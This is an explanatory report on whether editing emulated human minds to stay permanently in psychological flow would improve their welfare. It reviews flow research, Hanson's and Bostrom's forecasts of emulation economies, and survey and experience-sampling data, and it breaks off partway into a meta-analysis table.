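# Permanent flow as an edit to raise the welfare of emulated minds

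## What flow is and what it would mean to make it permanent in an emulation

Flow is a state in which a person is completely absorbed in a task, has a sense of effortless control, and finds the experience rewarding in itself. The psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi introduced the concept in 1975, and the state is commonly called being "in the zone". Psychologists have since looked for it in many groups, including scientists, doctors, schoolteachers and software engineers.

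Some writers on the future of minds suggest that if a human mind could run as a program, its owner might choose or alter it so that it was always in flow. They see this as the best reason to hope that hard-working digital minds would live well. This report uses "permanent-flow edit" for any change meant to keep such a mind in flow, or something like it, whenever it is running. Whether the edit would benefit the mind depends on what flow is, and psychologists do not fully agree about that.

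### Painters, climbers and chess players

In 1963, Csikszentmihalyi was a doctoral student at the University of Chicago, studying creativity by watching artists work for hundreds of hours. According to *The Man Who Found the Flow*, a profile in the magazine Lion's Roar, the artists painted as if in a trance, ignoring time, hunger and tiredness. When they finished a picture, the trance lifted and they put the canvas aside. They would presumably have kept looking at the picture if that was what they wanted, so it seems they wanted the activity of painting itself.

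In *Flow*, a piece for the website Edge, Csikszentmihalyi recalls a similar experience from his childhood. When he was ten and the war was breaking up the world he had taken for granted, he played chess and forgot about the war for hours at a time. This worked only against opponents near his own level. Very strong players were not much fun, and against weak ones his mind wandered.

For the book that named the state, *Beyond Boredom and Anxiety* (1975), he interviewed rock climbers, chess players, dancers, composers, surgeons and athletes about the most challenging phases of the things they most liked doing. Moneta (2017), in *Applications of Flow to Work*, counts six themes that the accounts shared, different as the occupations were. Later research added three more, which makes the classic nine components. Three of the nine describe the situation a person is in:

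- Challenge–skill balance, the match between how hard the task seems and how able the person feels.
- Clear goals, so that the person knows at each moment what to do next.
- Immediate and unambiguous feedback on how it is going.

The other six describe what the state is like from inside:

- Concentration on a narrow field. "When I start, I really do shut out the world", one interviewee said.
- A merging of action and awareness, in which people no longer feel separate from what they are doing.
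- Loss of self-consciousness.
- A sense of control over one's own actions.
- A changed sense of time, which often seems to speed up or drop out of notice.
- "Autotelic" experience, meaning that the activity is its own reward.

Csikszentmihalyi's 1975 book listed the conditions for flow and the feelings of flow under one heading, "Elements of the flow experience". Abuhamdeh (2020), in *Investigating the "Flow" Experience*, points out that Csikszentmihalyi's group began to separate them consistently only around 2000. By then many researchers were inferring flow from the conditions alone, counting a person as in flow whenever challenge and skill were both above that person's own average. That rule often classifies a quarter or more of ordinary life as flow, which is odd for a state Csikszentmihalyi had described as rare. Abuhamdeh found 24 different ways of measuring flow across 42 recent studies,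 17 of which left out enjoyment.

### From nine components to three

Norsworthy, Dimmock and colleagues (2023) tried to clear this up in *Psychological Flow Scale (PFS)*. They started from an earlier review of more than 230 works on flow, which together used 141 measures and 108 terms. They argue that researchers keep describing the same three features in different words. Absorption is undistracted attention together with the merging of action and awareness. Effortless control is feeling firmly in command of the task while it seems to take less effort than usual. Intrinsic reward is feeling good at a comfortable level of arousal.

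Norsworthy and colleagues take balance, goals and feedback off the list and put them in a separate category of causes, which they call optimal challenge. They treat the loss of self-consciousness and the distortion of time as side effects of absorption. On their account, as a task demands more attention, the brain turns down functions it can spare, including self-reflection and keeping track of time. It matters for what follows that the task's demands cause this reduction.

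Norsworthy and colleagues then wrote a nine-question scale and tested it on 913 adults, who answered straight after an activity they had chosen. The answers fitted three dimensions under one general factor, after the researchers dropped an unexpected fourth that they labelled "intuiting". Wojtasiński, Tużnik and colleagues (2025), in *The flow experience*, found the same structure in a Polish laboratory, where 140 people rated themselves over 20 rounds of chasing a moving disc with a cursor. So the three features do tend to occur together. Neither study could test whether challenge–skill balance belongs with them, because Norsworthy's team had left questions about balance off the scale from the start.

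The main dispute is whether a balance between challenge and skill is part of flow. Corinna Peifer and Stefan Engeser reduce flow to absorption, enjoyment and a perceived balance between demands and skill. They take the perceived balance to represent the high control that people feel in flow. Peifer and colleagues (2022), in *A Scoping Review of Flow Research*, similarly adopt a definition on which people report flow "when facing a challenging activity" that they feel able to cope with. Norsworthy and colleagues object that nearly everyone, including Peifer and Engeser, treats balance as a cause of flow, and that a cause should not also be counted as part of its effect. They add that many states combine high control with strenuous effort, so effortlessness is what distinguishes flow. They also think people can be in flow when nothing tests their skill, as in an interesting conversation.

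For human beings not much hangs on this, since a person who wants the feeling has to go and find a suitable task either way. For a mind that an engineer can alter, a lot does. If balance is only a cause, the engineer might produce the effect by some other cause and leave the task out. If balance is part of what flow is, taking it away takes flow away too. (Even then there is a loophole: the component in Peifer's list is *perceived* balance, and an engineer might be able to supply the perception.)

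### Minds as software

An emulation is a hypothetical program that reproduces the workings of a particular human brain closely enough to think and act as that person would. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, distinguish it from a simulation, which need only match the outputs. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. It can write convincingly in the diarist's voice, but if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it will probably make something up. An emulation would recall the memory or report that there is none. Nobody is close to emulating a person. The largest complete wiring map of a brain, which Januszewski and Jain (2026) presented in *A connectomics milestone* in September 2026, covers the roughly 166,000 neurons of a male fruit fly, while a human brain has 86 billion. The same month,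 Mineault (2026) explained in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that popular videos of "fly brains" playing video games did not show uploaded flies. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, from May 2026, estimates that full emulations of the fruit fly and the zebrafish will take three to eight years, and that a human emulation will probably take a few decades.

Zanichelli and colleagues leave consciousness aside. It matters here because flow is an experience, and a program that felt nothing would gain nothing from it. The rest of this report assumes that an emulation would feel what the person would have felt.

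An emulation's owner could do four things to it that nobody can do to a brain. The owner could copy it and run the same mind many times over, save its complete state at a given moment, restart it from that moment as often as desired, and edit it by changing one part while leaving the others alone. Editing requires a great deal of understanding of how the mind works, while the other three require none. Even the prior question of which biological details a faithful emulation needs is unresolved, according to Zanichelli and colleagues.

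These powers affect how long flow can last. The painters' absorption ended when they finished the picture, and it must sometimes have ended because they had to eat or sleep. An emulation needs no food, and its owner could restore it to a rested state at will. The owner also decides what it does after finishing a picture.

### Four ways to make flow permanent

A publisher might use an emulation of a skilled proofreader with thirty years' experience to read proofs. On a good morning, she becomes absorbed in a dense, heavily footnoted history book for an hour and a half. It has enough subtle errors to keep her searching and require her skill. Her absorption ends when she reaches the index or a query that only the author can settle. The publisher would like her to stay absorbed all day.

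Moneta remarks that an organisation probably cannot act directly on the absorption and concentration of its human staff and has to work on the conditions that lead to them. If the staff are emulations, the publisher has four options.

The publisher can get more flow through selection, by copying people who already enter it easily. It scans two hundred proofreaders, finds the one who enters flow most readily, and runs a thousand copies of her. The other 199 lose out because nobody runs them. An unsigned post on the blog Overcoming Bias, *Does life flow towards flow?*, argues that employers would favour people who enter flow easily anyway. People do differ enough for selection to matter. Moneta reports that in one sample of British workers 32.7 per cent said they had never had a flow experience, even when the researchers described it in moderate language. But selection alone does not make flow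 permanent. It does not change the chosen mind, so she can still be bored by an index, dislike a bad manuscript, or stop.

With task arrangement, the publisher gets more flow by giving the worker an unbroken series of tasks that suit her. It sends dull pages, such as the indexes, elsewhere and has the next chapter ready when she finishes this one, so she never reaches the point at which the painters lost interest. The chapters get harder as her skill improves. The publisher also has to arrange feedback, because a proofreader knows when she has caught an error but usually doesn't find out which ones she missed. It might plant errors and tell her immediately which ones she overlooked.

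Getting the difficulty right is the bigger problem. How hard the text seems to the reader has to match how able she feels, and outside measures track those perceptions only loosely. In a study of expert chess players that Moneta cites, the gap in official rating between a player and the opponent correlated at only −0.39 with how challenging the player found the game. Moneta also describes a model by Lucía Ceja and José Navarro in which, near the threshold of flow, a minimal change in challenge or skill can abruptly move a worker into a better or worse state, with roughly even odds. A publisher with spare copies of the reader could try each chapter on a test copy and give her only the chapters that worked, but the test copies would then get all the bored and anxious hours. The reader's own mind stays whole, and her absorption is still a response to a real text, but she loses variety, idle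 time and any say in what she reads next.

State restart means saving an emulation while it is in flow and running it again from that point. A reader's comment under *Does life flow towards flow?* proposes a mild version, in which an employer stores a worker in many states, records how well each one performs, and begins every shift from the best, such as the one just back from a wonderful holiday. That preserves a good mood. Preserving flow is harder, because flow is absorption in a particular task. Suppose the publisher saves the proofreader at 10.40, deep in page 212 of the history book. If it restarts her on page 212, she is in flow but repeats work that is already done. If it swaps in a page of a cookbook, she finds herself in the middle of an unfamiliar text and may well lose her flow. It might be better to save her at the start of a new chapter, when she is already concentrating but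 not yet absorbed in a particular sentence.

If that works, she reads for forty minutes, then the publisher halts the program before her attention slackens and restarts her from the saved moment with another chapter. Within each run, her skill and her involvement with the page are as real as they were on the original morning. But she keeps nothing she learns, never sees a book finished, and doesn't remember the thousand runs before. It is also unclear who has the permanent flow, because although all of the running time is flow, it is split into many separate forty-minute runs, none of which leads to the next.

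The last option is to hold the simulated brain directly in the activity pattern of flow, whatever the task. Holding the entire pattern fixed would stop her from reading, since reading consists of changes in brain activity. An engineer would have to hold some features steady, perhaps focused attention, reduced self-monitoring and the feeling of reward, and let the rest vary. Nobody yet has a model in which to try this. Zanichelli and colleagues note that current models still largely omit neuromodulation, the brain's chemical adjustment of its own activity. Dopamine, which Norsworthy and colleagues connect with the reward in flow, works partly through neuromodulation.

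If the hold succeeded, the proofreader would feel absorbed and in control whether she was reading the history book, the index, or a page of random letters, which would solve the publisher's scheduling problem. But her sense of control would no longer be related to whether she was actually in control, as it is in ordinary flow. She could miss every third error and feel as sure of herself as ever. She would be free to stop but would have very little reason to, because she would no longer feel the boredom or frustration that might have prompted her to slow down or quit. The word "emulation" would also fit her less well. Under the definition that Zanichelli and colleagues use, an emulation behaves like the original for the same underlying reasons, and the held proofreader is absorbed for a reason that never operated in the original woman.

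Permanence raises a further difficulty, whichever method produces it. Norsworthy and colleagues define effortless control as a task feeling less effortful than is typical *for that person*. After a year of unbroken flow, effortlessness would be typical for the emulated woman, so she would no longer meet the definition. That could be an accident of wording, and one could always compare her with the woman before the scan. But Csikszentmihalyi's own description also suggests that flow is exceptional. He called it "a landmark in memory for what life should be like". Abuhamdeh insists on this reading, on which flow is a peak by definition and "low flow" is a contradiction in terms. It would take some argument to show that such a peak could be permanent.

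Flow might be a feeling that someone could fix in place, or it might be a relation between a mind and a task. If it is a feeling, the history book is only its usual trigger, and an engineer could substitute another trigger without taking away anything that matters to the proofreader's flow. If it is a relation, she has to be absorbed in something she can do well or badly, and holding the feeling in place directly gives her only an imitation of flow. The painters' absorption ended with the picture, which fits both views, because the picture could have been causing a feeling or working on it could have been part of the state. We could tell the views apart by studying someone deeply absorbed in a task that requires no effort or skill, or someone perfectly matched to a task but not absorbed by it.

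## The argument that emulated workers could live in flow

In *The Age of Em* (2016), where "em" is short for emulation, Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, expects that if emulations become cheap, most of them will be poor and will spend most of their time working. The idea that they might live in flow grew out of this forecast, as a reason to think that such a life could still be good.

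### Hanson's forecast

The forecast depends on copying workers. *Book Review*, an essay about Hanson's book on the blog Slate Star Codex, gives the example of a company with a thousand vacancies for programmers. It needs to find only one very good, very hard-working programmer, whom it can then copy a thousand times. If any employer can add skilled workers this way, wages fall until they just cover the rent on the hardware that runs a worker. The proofreader might refuse to let copies of herself work for so little, but wages would still fall if one comparable proofreader agreed.

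Hanson told MIT IDE, a research initiative on the digital economy, that most emulations would be copies of the best few hundred humans and would last only a few hours before they ended or retired. Tiredness is one reason for such short lives. He estimates that mental fatigue lowers performance by about 0.1 per cent a minute and rest restores it by about 1 per cent a minute, so workers need roughly a tenth of the day for breaks. He therefore expects employers to design many tasks to take about an hour, and many copies to last about as long as the task. This is close to state restart, although Hanson does not mention flow in his argument.

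The Slate Star Codex reviewer describes a related scheme that would also keep morale high. One emulation takes a holiday every day. Each morning the employer makes a thousand copies of it, works them for twenty-four hours and deletes them. Every copy remembers a life of constant holiday, and at any moment 99.9 per cent of the company's emulations are at work.

Hanson thinks these lives would be worth living. The economist Bryan Caplan, in a critical review for Econlib, quotes the main passage, in which Hanson writes that poor emulations need not suffer hunger, pain, sickness or grime, and that poverty would hurt less where most people are poor. He adds that these emulations could have excellent entertainment, and a comfortable retirement once they could no longer compete. Elsewhere, he has judged from the workaholics he knows, many of them engineers, that workaholics' lives are usually at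 least half as worth living as average lives, and often far more.

Most of the passage concerns miseries that emulations would escape, or the little time they would have off. It doesn't explain why their working hours, which are most of their hours, would be good to live through, since a warm and healthy proofreader can still be bored. Hanson does make one remark about the work itself. He expects automation to leave most jobs "at least modestly mentally challenging", and a suitable challenge is one of the conditions for flow.

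### Why employers might copy people who enter flow

In *Does life flow towards flow?*, a response to Hanson, the blogger accepts that some people love their work and that copies of them could be very happy. But the blogger points out that employers would not copy people for loving their work, so those people would also have to be "the best employees money can buy".

People are most productive, and most satisfied, when they are in flow, which means being completely absorbed in a clear and challenging task that they can manage. Some people enter flow much more readily than others. The blogger says that, if Csikszentmihalyi is right, these people are also talented, motivated and suited to their work, which makes them ideal employees. An economy that copies ideal employees would copy these people most, and they would soon make up most of the workforce.

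The blogger limits the claim in two ways. Most work does not combine clear goals, a suitable challenge and quick feedback, so flow is not all that common. The argument also covers only "the immediate term", while emulations still have human minds. In the long run, competition might favour minds that do the work of the future very well but find life unpleasant. The blogger finds it hopeful that humans evolved a capacity for flow at all, and would be more hopeful if flow turned out to be common among hunter-gatherers, or if other species had something like it. One reader suggested dogs, which seem to take joy in running, chasing and searching, and whose brains are mostly like ours. This is some evidence that dogs enjoy themselves, but little evidence either way on whether they need a challenge that suits their skill.

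Even if each person is most productive in flow, an employer choosing whom to copy may find that people who are often in flow are less productive than others who rarely are. The blogger doesn't discuss this gap in the selection step. A proofreader who is often in flow may do her best work then and still catch fewer errors than a colleague who never enjoys a page but checks everything twice.

The argument works only if output is correlated across people with flow proneness, which is a person's lasting tendency to enter flow often. The stronger the correlation, the more flow the employer gets. Suppose both traits follow a bell curve among two hundred proofreaders. On average, the best of them will be about 2.75 standard deviations above the mean in output. Her expected flow proneness is that figure multiplied by the correlation. With a correlation of 0.3, it is about 0.8 standard deviations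 above the mean, higher than that of roughly four in five of her colleagues. With a correlation of 0.1, it is higher than that of about three in five. Employers who searched the whole world would find someone with more extreme output, but the same calculation would apply. Selecting for output can therefore raise flow a good deal without producing anyone who is in flow all day.

Employers might also value other traits more. Caplan asks why they wouldn't copy the most "robot-like" humans, people with little personal life who are content to serve without complaint. Someone who patiently checks a dull index may not be someone who loses herself in a history book, and a publisher with a lot of indexes might prefer the patient checker. Copies of her might be content without being in flow.

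### Distress, losing and fear

Several readers commented on the post that workers in an economy like Hanson's would be unlikely to find flow. One argued that flow is incompatible with distress and that a human-like mind living near subsistence would probably be distressed. The same reader expected the jobs with well-matched challenges and quick feedback to fill quickly, leaving most emulations to survive on the remaining work.

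Hanson answered a similar worry about poverty in *Superintelligence 18*, an online discussion among readers of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. He wrote that a low wage is not like slavery, and that most people in history have been poor. Emulations might be poor in that they had to work many hours, but they would feel no cold, hunger or pain unless they wanted to. Another participant objected that competition would take away any comforts that proved distracting, because emulations indifferent to comfort would get more done. The replies were that surroundings can be luxurious without being very distracting, and that people really need "something to be enthusiastic about".

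This deals with cold and hunger, but an emulation at subsistence has another worry, that it may stop running if it no longer earns enough to pay for its hardware. The best reply came from a reader of the original post who was more likely to enter flow in squash tournaments and maths tests than in training or homework. This reader suspected that flow and distress arise in the same kind of situation, with flow as the desirable alternative. Rock climbers were among the first people Csikszentmihalyi interviewed about flow, so danger doesn't rule it out. But climbers and squash players choose their contests and can go home afterwards. And if the same situation can produce either state, higher stakes might bring more distress as well as more flow.

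Another reader asked what it feels like to lose. In a struggle for survival, nobody adjusts the challenges to the players' skill, and unless some authority enforces fairness, someone has to lose. People whom employers never copy have no emulations to experience losing. Copying might also make the remaining contests more even. If every proofreader on the market is a copy of the same woman, each competes with others exactly as good as she is, much like the evenly matched chess games that absorbed Csikszentmihalyi as a boy. But once somebody scans a better proofreader, all the copies fall behind together, and concentrating harder won't save them. The comfortable retirement Hanson describes would make losing easier to bear if they could afford it. One way to pay for it, described in the Slate Star Codex review, is for thousands of copies to pool their savings and for all but one, picked at random,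 to disappear.

Employers might even want frightened workers. Hanson argues in his book that employers in advanced industries rarely punish workers with pain, which suggests that pain is a poor motivator. Caplan answers that employers avoid it because their workers would quit. Stalin's nuclear scientists could not quit and feared execution if the bomb came late.

Hanson and Caplan continued the argument in a second piece on Econlib (2016). Hanson replied that threats of pain seem to help only with the most routine and physical labour. He thought the best comparison for emulations is the few hundred most productive people in the world today, and said such threats "are not remotely what motivate" them. Caplan answered that motivation researchers study people who are free to leave. He added that threats worked badly in historical slavery partly because owners didn't know how much each slave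 could do, so they set quotas that led to a lot of pointless punishment. An owner of copies would have a much better idea of how much each one could do.

Caplan is right that evidence from free workers can't settle how unfree workers would respond to threats. But his main example is weak, because American scientists built the first atomic bomb at least as quickly without anyone threatening to execute them. The dispute matters for flow because an owner whose workers can't leave doesn't have to keep the work bearable, as an employer of free workers does, and can choose whatever state of mind gets the most done.

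### From choosing workers to editing them

The philosopher Nick Bostrom develops that thought in *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?* (2014), a passage from *Superintelligence*. He first sets aside three ways of guessing how emulations would feel. It doesn't matter whether people today would hate such a life. Most people in surveys call themselves quite happy or very happy, with an average of 3.1 on a scale from 1 to 4, but we can infer little about emulations from this. Nor does it help much to weigh emulations' longer hours against their freedom from aches and illness, because their owners could adjust their mood directly, with "the digital equivalent of drugs or neurosurgery".

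In a competitive economy, investors who want the best return would then choose the emulations' moods. So for Bostrom, how happy emulations would be depends on which moods are most productive.

Bostrom doesn't claim to know which attitude works best in most jobs. If it is "joyful eagerness", the emulation economy "could be quite paradisiacal". But it might instead be "a sullen or anxious fixation" on getting the work done without mistakes. Happy workers might be more prone to flights of fancy, which many employers don't want. Proofreading fits this gloomier possibility well, since the job is to catch mistakes, not to contribute ideas. To illustrate how bad it could be, Bostrom describes a runner on a steep treadmill whose next break is death, 49 years away.

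Bostrom also gives a reason to distrust human happiness as a guide to how happy emulated workers would be. Cheerfulness may have evolved partly as a signal of health, social standing and confidence about the future. People who sent that signal may have been more popular, so natural selection may have made humans more cheerful than efficient work requires. An owner who cared only about output would have no use for the excess. This weakens one of the blogger's hopes, because even if hunter-gatherers often experience flow, a disposition that helped people on the savannah might not help an edited mind in a virtual office.

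The blogger's argument depends on copying people without editing their minds. If absorption and enjoyment go together in human beings, an employer who copies the most absorbed workers also gets workers who enjoy the job, even if the employer doesn't care about their enjoyment. Editing could separate the two. A publisher most obviously wants the absorption, and would have a reason to keep the enjoyment only if it helped the proofreader do her job, for instance by stopping her attention from wandering. If fear held her attention just as well, the market would no longer favour flow. Bostrom's anxious fixation is roughly the absorption of flow without the enjoyment.

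The Slate Star Codex reviewer imagines two edits of this kind. The first is a simulated stimulant, which an employer could limit to the parts of the brain where it helps. Emulations have no bodies for the drug to harm, and the employer could replace a damaged mind from a backup. A worker whose thoughts began to drift would get a larger dose. The second is a switch that lets the boss control the worker's reward centre. The worker might feel wonderful, but the pleasure would be a reward from the boss, whereas in flow it comes from doing the task. With both edits in place, the reviewer writes, workers would never want to think about anything but their work. Of the four options for the proofreader, this would be a direct hold.

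Such precise changes may not be possible. Hanson imagined only modest "tweaks". When a reader of Caplan's review suggested that owners would remove self-awareness and keep the intellect, Hanson replied that nobody knows of a part of the brain for self-awareness that could be removed without damaging the rest. The reader answered that people who could emulate a whole brain would surely understand it much better than we do now. Enjoyment might be as hard to remove as self-awareness, if it helps to keep attention on the task.

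Both could be right about different periods. Owners could probably copy minds well before they could edit them, so they might at first have to accept workers who enjoy their work, and only later learn to separate the enjoyment from the ability. The argument for flow would then be strongest for the first emulations and would weaken as the engineers improved, much as the blogger feared of the long run. Bostrom goes further and suggests that later kinds of artificial mind might not feel pleasure or pain, or might not be conscious.

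Because the outcome is so uncertain, Bostrom would like somebody to be able to step in if things went badly, and perhaps "some sort of escape hatch" that let emulations choose oblivion if life became permanently worse than nothing. The hatch would help a miserable worker only if she could want to use it, and an owner who can choose her mood might also be able to remove that wish without relieving her misery.

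### What has to be true

For the market to give emulated workers lives full of flow, all of the following would have to hold:

1. There is work that emulations can do more cheaply than anything else can. Hanson assumed that emulations would arrive before human-level AI. Since a human emulation is probably still decades away, that order now looks unlikely.
2. Employers copy workers for their output, and nothing in law or custom stops them from making as many copies as they can use.
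3. People do better work in flow than out of it, in the kinds of job that employers pay for.
4. People who enter flow easily outperform people who don't, by enough that choosing workers for output also chooses them for flow.
5. Flow is good for the person who has it, and stays good when it fills nearly all of the working hours.
6. Enough jobs have clear goals, suitable challenges and quick feedback, or employers can rearrange them so that they do.
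7. Flow survives when the stakes are high and the worker did not choose the task and cannot leave it.
8. Enjoyment adds to output, or nobody can remove it without losing output. The argument needs this only once owners can edit their workers.

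## What interviews, sampled moments and surveys show about flow and well-being

Climbers and painters who describe flow to an interviewer are describing memorable moments. To learn what flow is like in an ordinary week, psychologists use experience sampling, in which a device signals people at random times and they write down what they are doing and how they feel. These reports are the most direct evidence on whether flow is good for the person who has it. Psychologists have had no one to study who is in flow for nearly all of their working hours, so it is harder to learn whether flow would stay good for such a person.

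In *Optimal experience in work and leisure*, Csikszentmihalyi and LeFevre (1989) followed 78 adult workers for a week in this way. They inferred flow from the workers' ratings of challenge and skill. A moment counted as flow if both ratings were above that worker's average for the week, and as apathy if both were below.

The workers reported "the great majority" of their flow moments on the job rather than in their free time. They felt better in flow, wherever they were. Being in flow affected nearly every measure of the quality of experience more than being at work did. The exceptions were relaxation and motivation. People were more motivated in leisure, however good or bad the experience was.

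According to Shortform's *The Paradox Jobs Pose to Flow*, a summary of Csikszentmihalyi's later account of the study, about a third of the sampled moments counted as flow. Leisure was often the low point of the week. Managers were apathetic for 61 per cent of their leisure but only 11 per cent of their work, and blue-collar workers for 46 and 23 per cent.

These shares depend heavily on the scoring rule. If challenge and skill rose and fell independently, each would be above average about half the time, and both together about a quarter of the time. If they followed a bell curve with a correlation of 0.5, both would be above average a third of the time. So a third of someone's moments could count as flow even if she was never deeply absorbed in anything. The rule also means that no one can be scored as permanently in flow, since nobody can be above her own average all week. If the emulated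 proofreader were always in flow and answered the same questions, the researchers would probably count her as in flow about as often as anyone else.

### The paradox of work

People had more flow at work than in leisure, and felt better in flow, yet at work they tended to wish they were doing something else. In their free time they were content to carry on, even when they were not in flow. Psychologists call this the paradox of work. Csikszentmihalyi and LeFevre offered two explanations. People may judge what they want by social convention, which treats work as a burden, and ignore how they feel. Or they may be bad at organising free time and fall back on television, which doesn't make them happy.

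Whether permanent flow would make emulated workers better off depends largely on whether their feelings or their wish to stop is the better guide to their welfare. If the wish is only a habit of thought, an owner could ignore it and leave the worker better off. But the wish may reflect something the flow score doesn't measure, in which case a worker could spend all day in flow and still have good reason to want the day to end.

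Engeser and Baumann (2014), in *Fluctuation of Flow and Affect in Everyday Life*, are reluctant to blame convention for people's wish to be doing something else while in flow at work. If people can be that wrong about what they want, it is hard to see why researchers should trust their other answers. They also point out that someone considering whether she would rather be doing something else can compare her job with anything, including her favourite hobby or a date. Under the 1989 rule, "flow" at work only meant demanding work that required skill, which many people would like a break from.

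So the researchers repeated the study with 100 employees, among them office staff, scientists and secretaries, who answered seven signals a day for a week, giving 4,476 usable moments. The researchers measured flow with ten statements, such as "I am totally absorbed in what I am doing", instead of inferring it. The employees rated happiness and stress separately. The researchers also split leisure into active pursuits, such as sport, reading and seeing friends, and passive ones, such as watching television. All three averages below are on scales from 1 to 7.

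| Activity | Flow | Happiness | Stress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 5.28 | 4.92 | 3.01 |
| Active leisure | 5.20 | 5.45 | 2.45 |
| Passive leisure | 4.33 | 5.24 | 2.34 |
| Chores, travel and other obligations | 4.71 | 4.97 | 2.91 |

Flow was still highest at work, so the old scoring rule did not create the paradox. But the margin over active leisure was small, and people were less happy and more stressed at work than in either kind of leisure. They therefore had good reason to want to be elsewhere, and wanting this did not mean they were confused about their feelings. Within active leisure, creative pursuits such as gardening, painting and making music averaged 5.72 for flow and 5.68 for happiness, both higher than at work, though this group included only 87 moments.

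The extra flow at work seems to come from the stakes. Engeser and Baumann also had people rate whether something important was at stake, whether they must not make any mistakes, and whether they were worried about failing. Work scored 3.07 on these questions and active leisure 1.73. Once the researchers adjusted for this difference, work no longer had more flow than active leisure. Higher stakes at work went with more flow and no loss of happiness, while in active leisure they went with less happiness. This is mildly encouraging for a proofreader, whose job is to avoid mistakes. But these employees had time off each evening, and presumably none of them expected to stop existing after a bad month. Engeser and Baumann expect high stakes to help only as long as people feel they are mastering the task.

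Some people show no paradox. Csikszentmihalyi describes Serafina Vinon, a 76-year-old woman in an Alpine hamlet, who got up at five to milk her cows and spent weeks every summer cutting hay on the high pastures. When an interviewer asked what she would do with all the time and money in the world, she laughed and listed the same chores. Italian psychologists interviewed ten of the hamlet's oldest residents, and all of them named work as their main source of flow. None wanted to work less, although by one count they worked sixteen hours a day.

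This is about as close to a life of flow as the interviews come, and it differs from the proofreader's life in ways that may matter. Serafina's tasks changed with the hour and the season, and in the evening she might play the accordion. Her neighbour Giuliana said she was content because she had no boss. Even there, families did not reliably pass on this attitude to work, since the residents' grandchildren would have worked less if they could.

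Csikszentmihalyi's other example, Joe Kramer, had a boss and a much worse workplace. He was a welder in a South Chicago railway-car plant that was very hot in summer and freezing in winter. He could do every job there and repair any machine, and he enjoyed the work. His manager said that with five more people like Joe, the plant would be the most efficient in the business. An employer of emulations could quickly make five copies of him. The other welders interviewed regarded their jobs as burdens and went to the saloon after work. Joe's flow depended at least as much on him as on the welding, which favours selecting suitable minds over rearranging their tasks. But Joe also went home each day to a rock garden where he had built sprinklers that made rainbows, and nobody knows how much he would have enjoyed the plant without it.

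### When challenge adds to enjoyment

Csikszentmihalyi's early interviews suggested that people most enjoy tasks that stretch them. Later studies across a wider range of activities did not consistently support this. People enjoyed feeling skilled, but they often enjoyed challenging activities no more than easy ones.

In *The importance of challenge for the enjoyment of intrinsically motivated, goal-directed activities*, Abuhamdeh and Csikszentmihalyi (2012) first studied people who played chess on the internet and rated each game afterwards. The players enjoyed games more when they found them challenging. They also preferred stronger opponents to weaker ones, and close games to one-sided ones. The website Pursuit of Happiness, which summarises the study, reports that enjoyment had a correlation of 0.68 with perceived challenge and 0.51 with perceived skill.

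They then analysed the answers of 1,109 young people who had carried signalling devices for a week. They compared 1,145 moments when the young people were pursuing a goal because they wanted to with 1,860 when they had some other reason, such as a school assignment. Challenge did more for enjoyment when the young people wanted to do the activity. This would explain the inconsistent results, because studies of everyday life include both activities people choose, such as chess, and ones they have to do, such as homework.

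A chapter of the right difficulty may therefore do little for a proofreader who doesn't want to read it. The publisher can adjust how hard the text is, but changing how much she wants to read it would need a different kind of edit. Making the text harder may not help her feel capable either. In *A Closer Look at the Challenge-Skills Relationship*, Reuteler-Maggio, Ceja and Navarro analysed 3,630 reports from 60 employees in 29 occupations. The sense of skill rose along with the sense of challenge in only 21.6 per cent of cases. For most people, harder work alone does not bring about the combination of challenge and skill that is supposed to produce flow.

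### Pleasant at the time, or afterwards

Psychology Today's *Finding Flow* illustrates flow with a skier whose attention is entirely on her body, her skis and the snow, leaving no room for conflicts or contradictions. She may also have no attention left to notice that she is happy. Engeser and Baumann accept that people may feel no joy during flow, but often express it when the activity ends or when they remember it. Reuteler-Maggio and colleagues define flow as immersion in an activity "that later provides a feeling of enjoyment". Norsworthy and colleagues, by contrast, count feeling good as part of flow.

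Sampled moments suggest that people in flow are a little happier than usual and a good deal more alert. In Engeser and Baumann's data, flow correlated at 0.31 with happiness at the same moment and at 0.59 with feeling energetic, awake and motivated. Squaring these correlations shows that flow shares about 10 per cent of its variation with happiness and 35 per cent with energy.

People are also fairly often absorbed without enjoying themselves. In a study by Lucía Ceja and José Navarro that Pursuit of Happiness summarises, 60 employees kept diaries over 21 working days, and within each person absorption and enjoyment had a correlation of 0.68. Even with a correlation that strong, if both followed a bell curve, a worker who was more absorbed than usual would be enjoying herself less than usual about a quarter of the time. An owner who wanted Bostrom's anxiously fixated worker would therefore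 not need a new kind of mind, and might only have to find such moments in an ordinary one and restart them.

All of these figures are limited because the signal interrupts whatever the person is doing, so anyone who reports being in flow has just come out of it. The owner of an emulation could question a copy and leave the original undisturbed, but the copy would also have to stop what it was doing to answer.

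If joy comes mainly after flow, people should be happier at the next signal after a spell of flow at work. Engeser and Baumann found that the earlier flow made no detectable difference, whether people went on to more work, leisure or chores, once they allowed for happiness at the first signal and flow at the second. This is weak evidence against an afterglow, because the signals were about two hours apart and only 130 pairs of signals ran from work into leisure. The study would have missed an afterglow that faded within half an hour. Engeser and Baumann cite an earlier study in which Clive Fullagar and Kevin Kelloway sampled 40 architecture students and did find better moods after flow.

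People also recall flow in different activities from those in which the pager studies recorded it. Moneta asked people to describe the activities in which they experienced flow and choose the one that best fitted the description. More than 58 per cent of those who had experienced flow chose a leisure activity, although the sampled workers had most of their flow on the job. Perhaps skiing is more memorable than a day at work whose challenges match the worker's skills, or perhaps work never produced the kind of absorption people recognise as flow.

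If much of what is good about flow comes from looking back on it, a state that never ends would lose that good. Under task arrangement, the proofreader gets the next chapter before she can be pleased with the last one. Under state restart, the publisher discards her memory of the forty minutes before she can enjoy it. The publisher could give her five minutes at the end of each run to feel satisfied, but then her flow would no longer be permanent, and a publisher that cared only about output would cut the five minutes. An experience may be good without the person noticing at the time, but mood ratings couldn't confirm that.

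### Flow at work and lasting well-being

Researchers mostly use questionnaires to study lasting well-being, which a good mood at one signal does not establish. In *Antecedents and outcomes of work-related flow*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2023) pooled 113 studies of flow at work with 60,110 participants in all. They expressed the results as correlations, corrected for the unreliability of the questionnaires. By convention, a correlation of 0.1 is small, 0.3 medium and 0.5 large.

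| Outcome | Studies | People | Correlation with flow | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job satisfaction | 5 | 2,528 | 0.67 | 0.55 to 0.76 |
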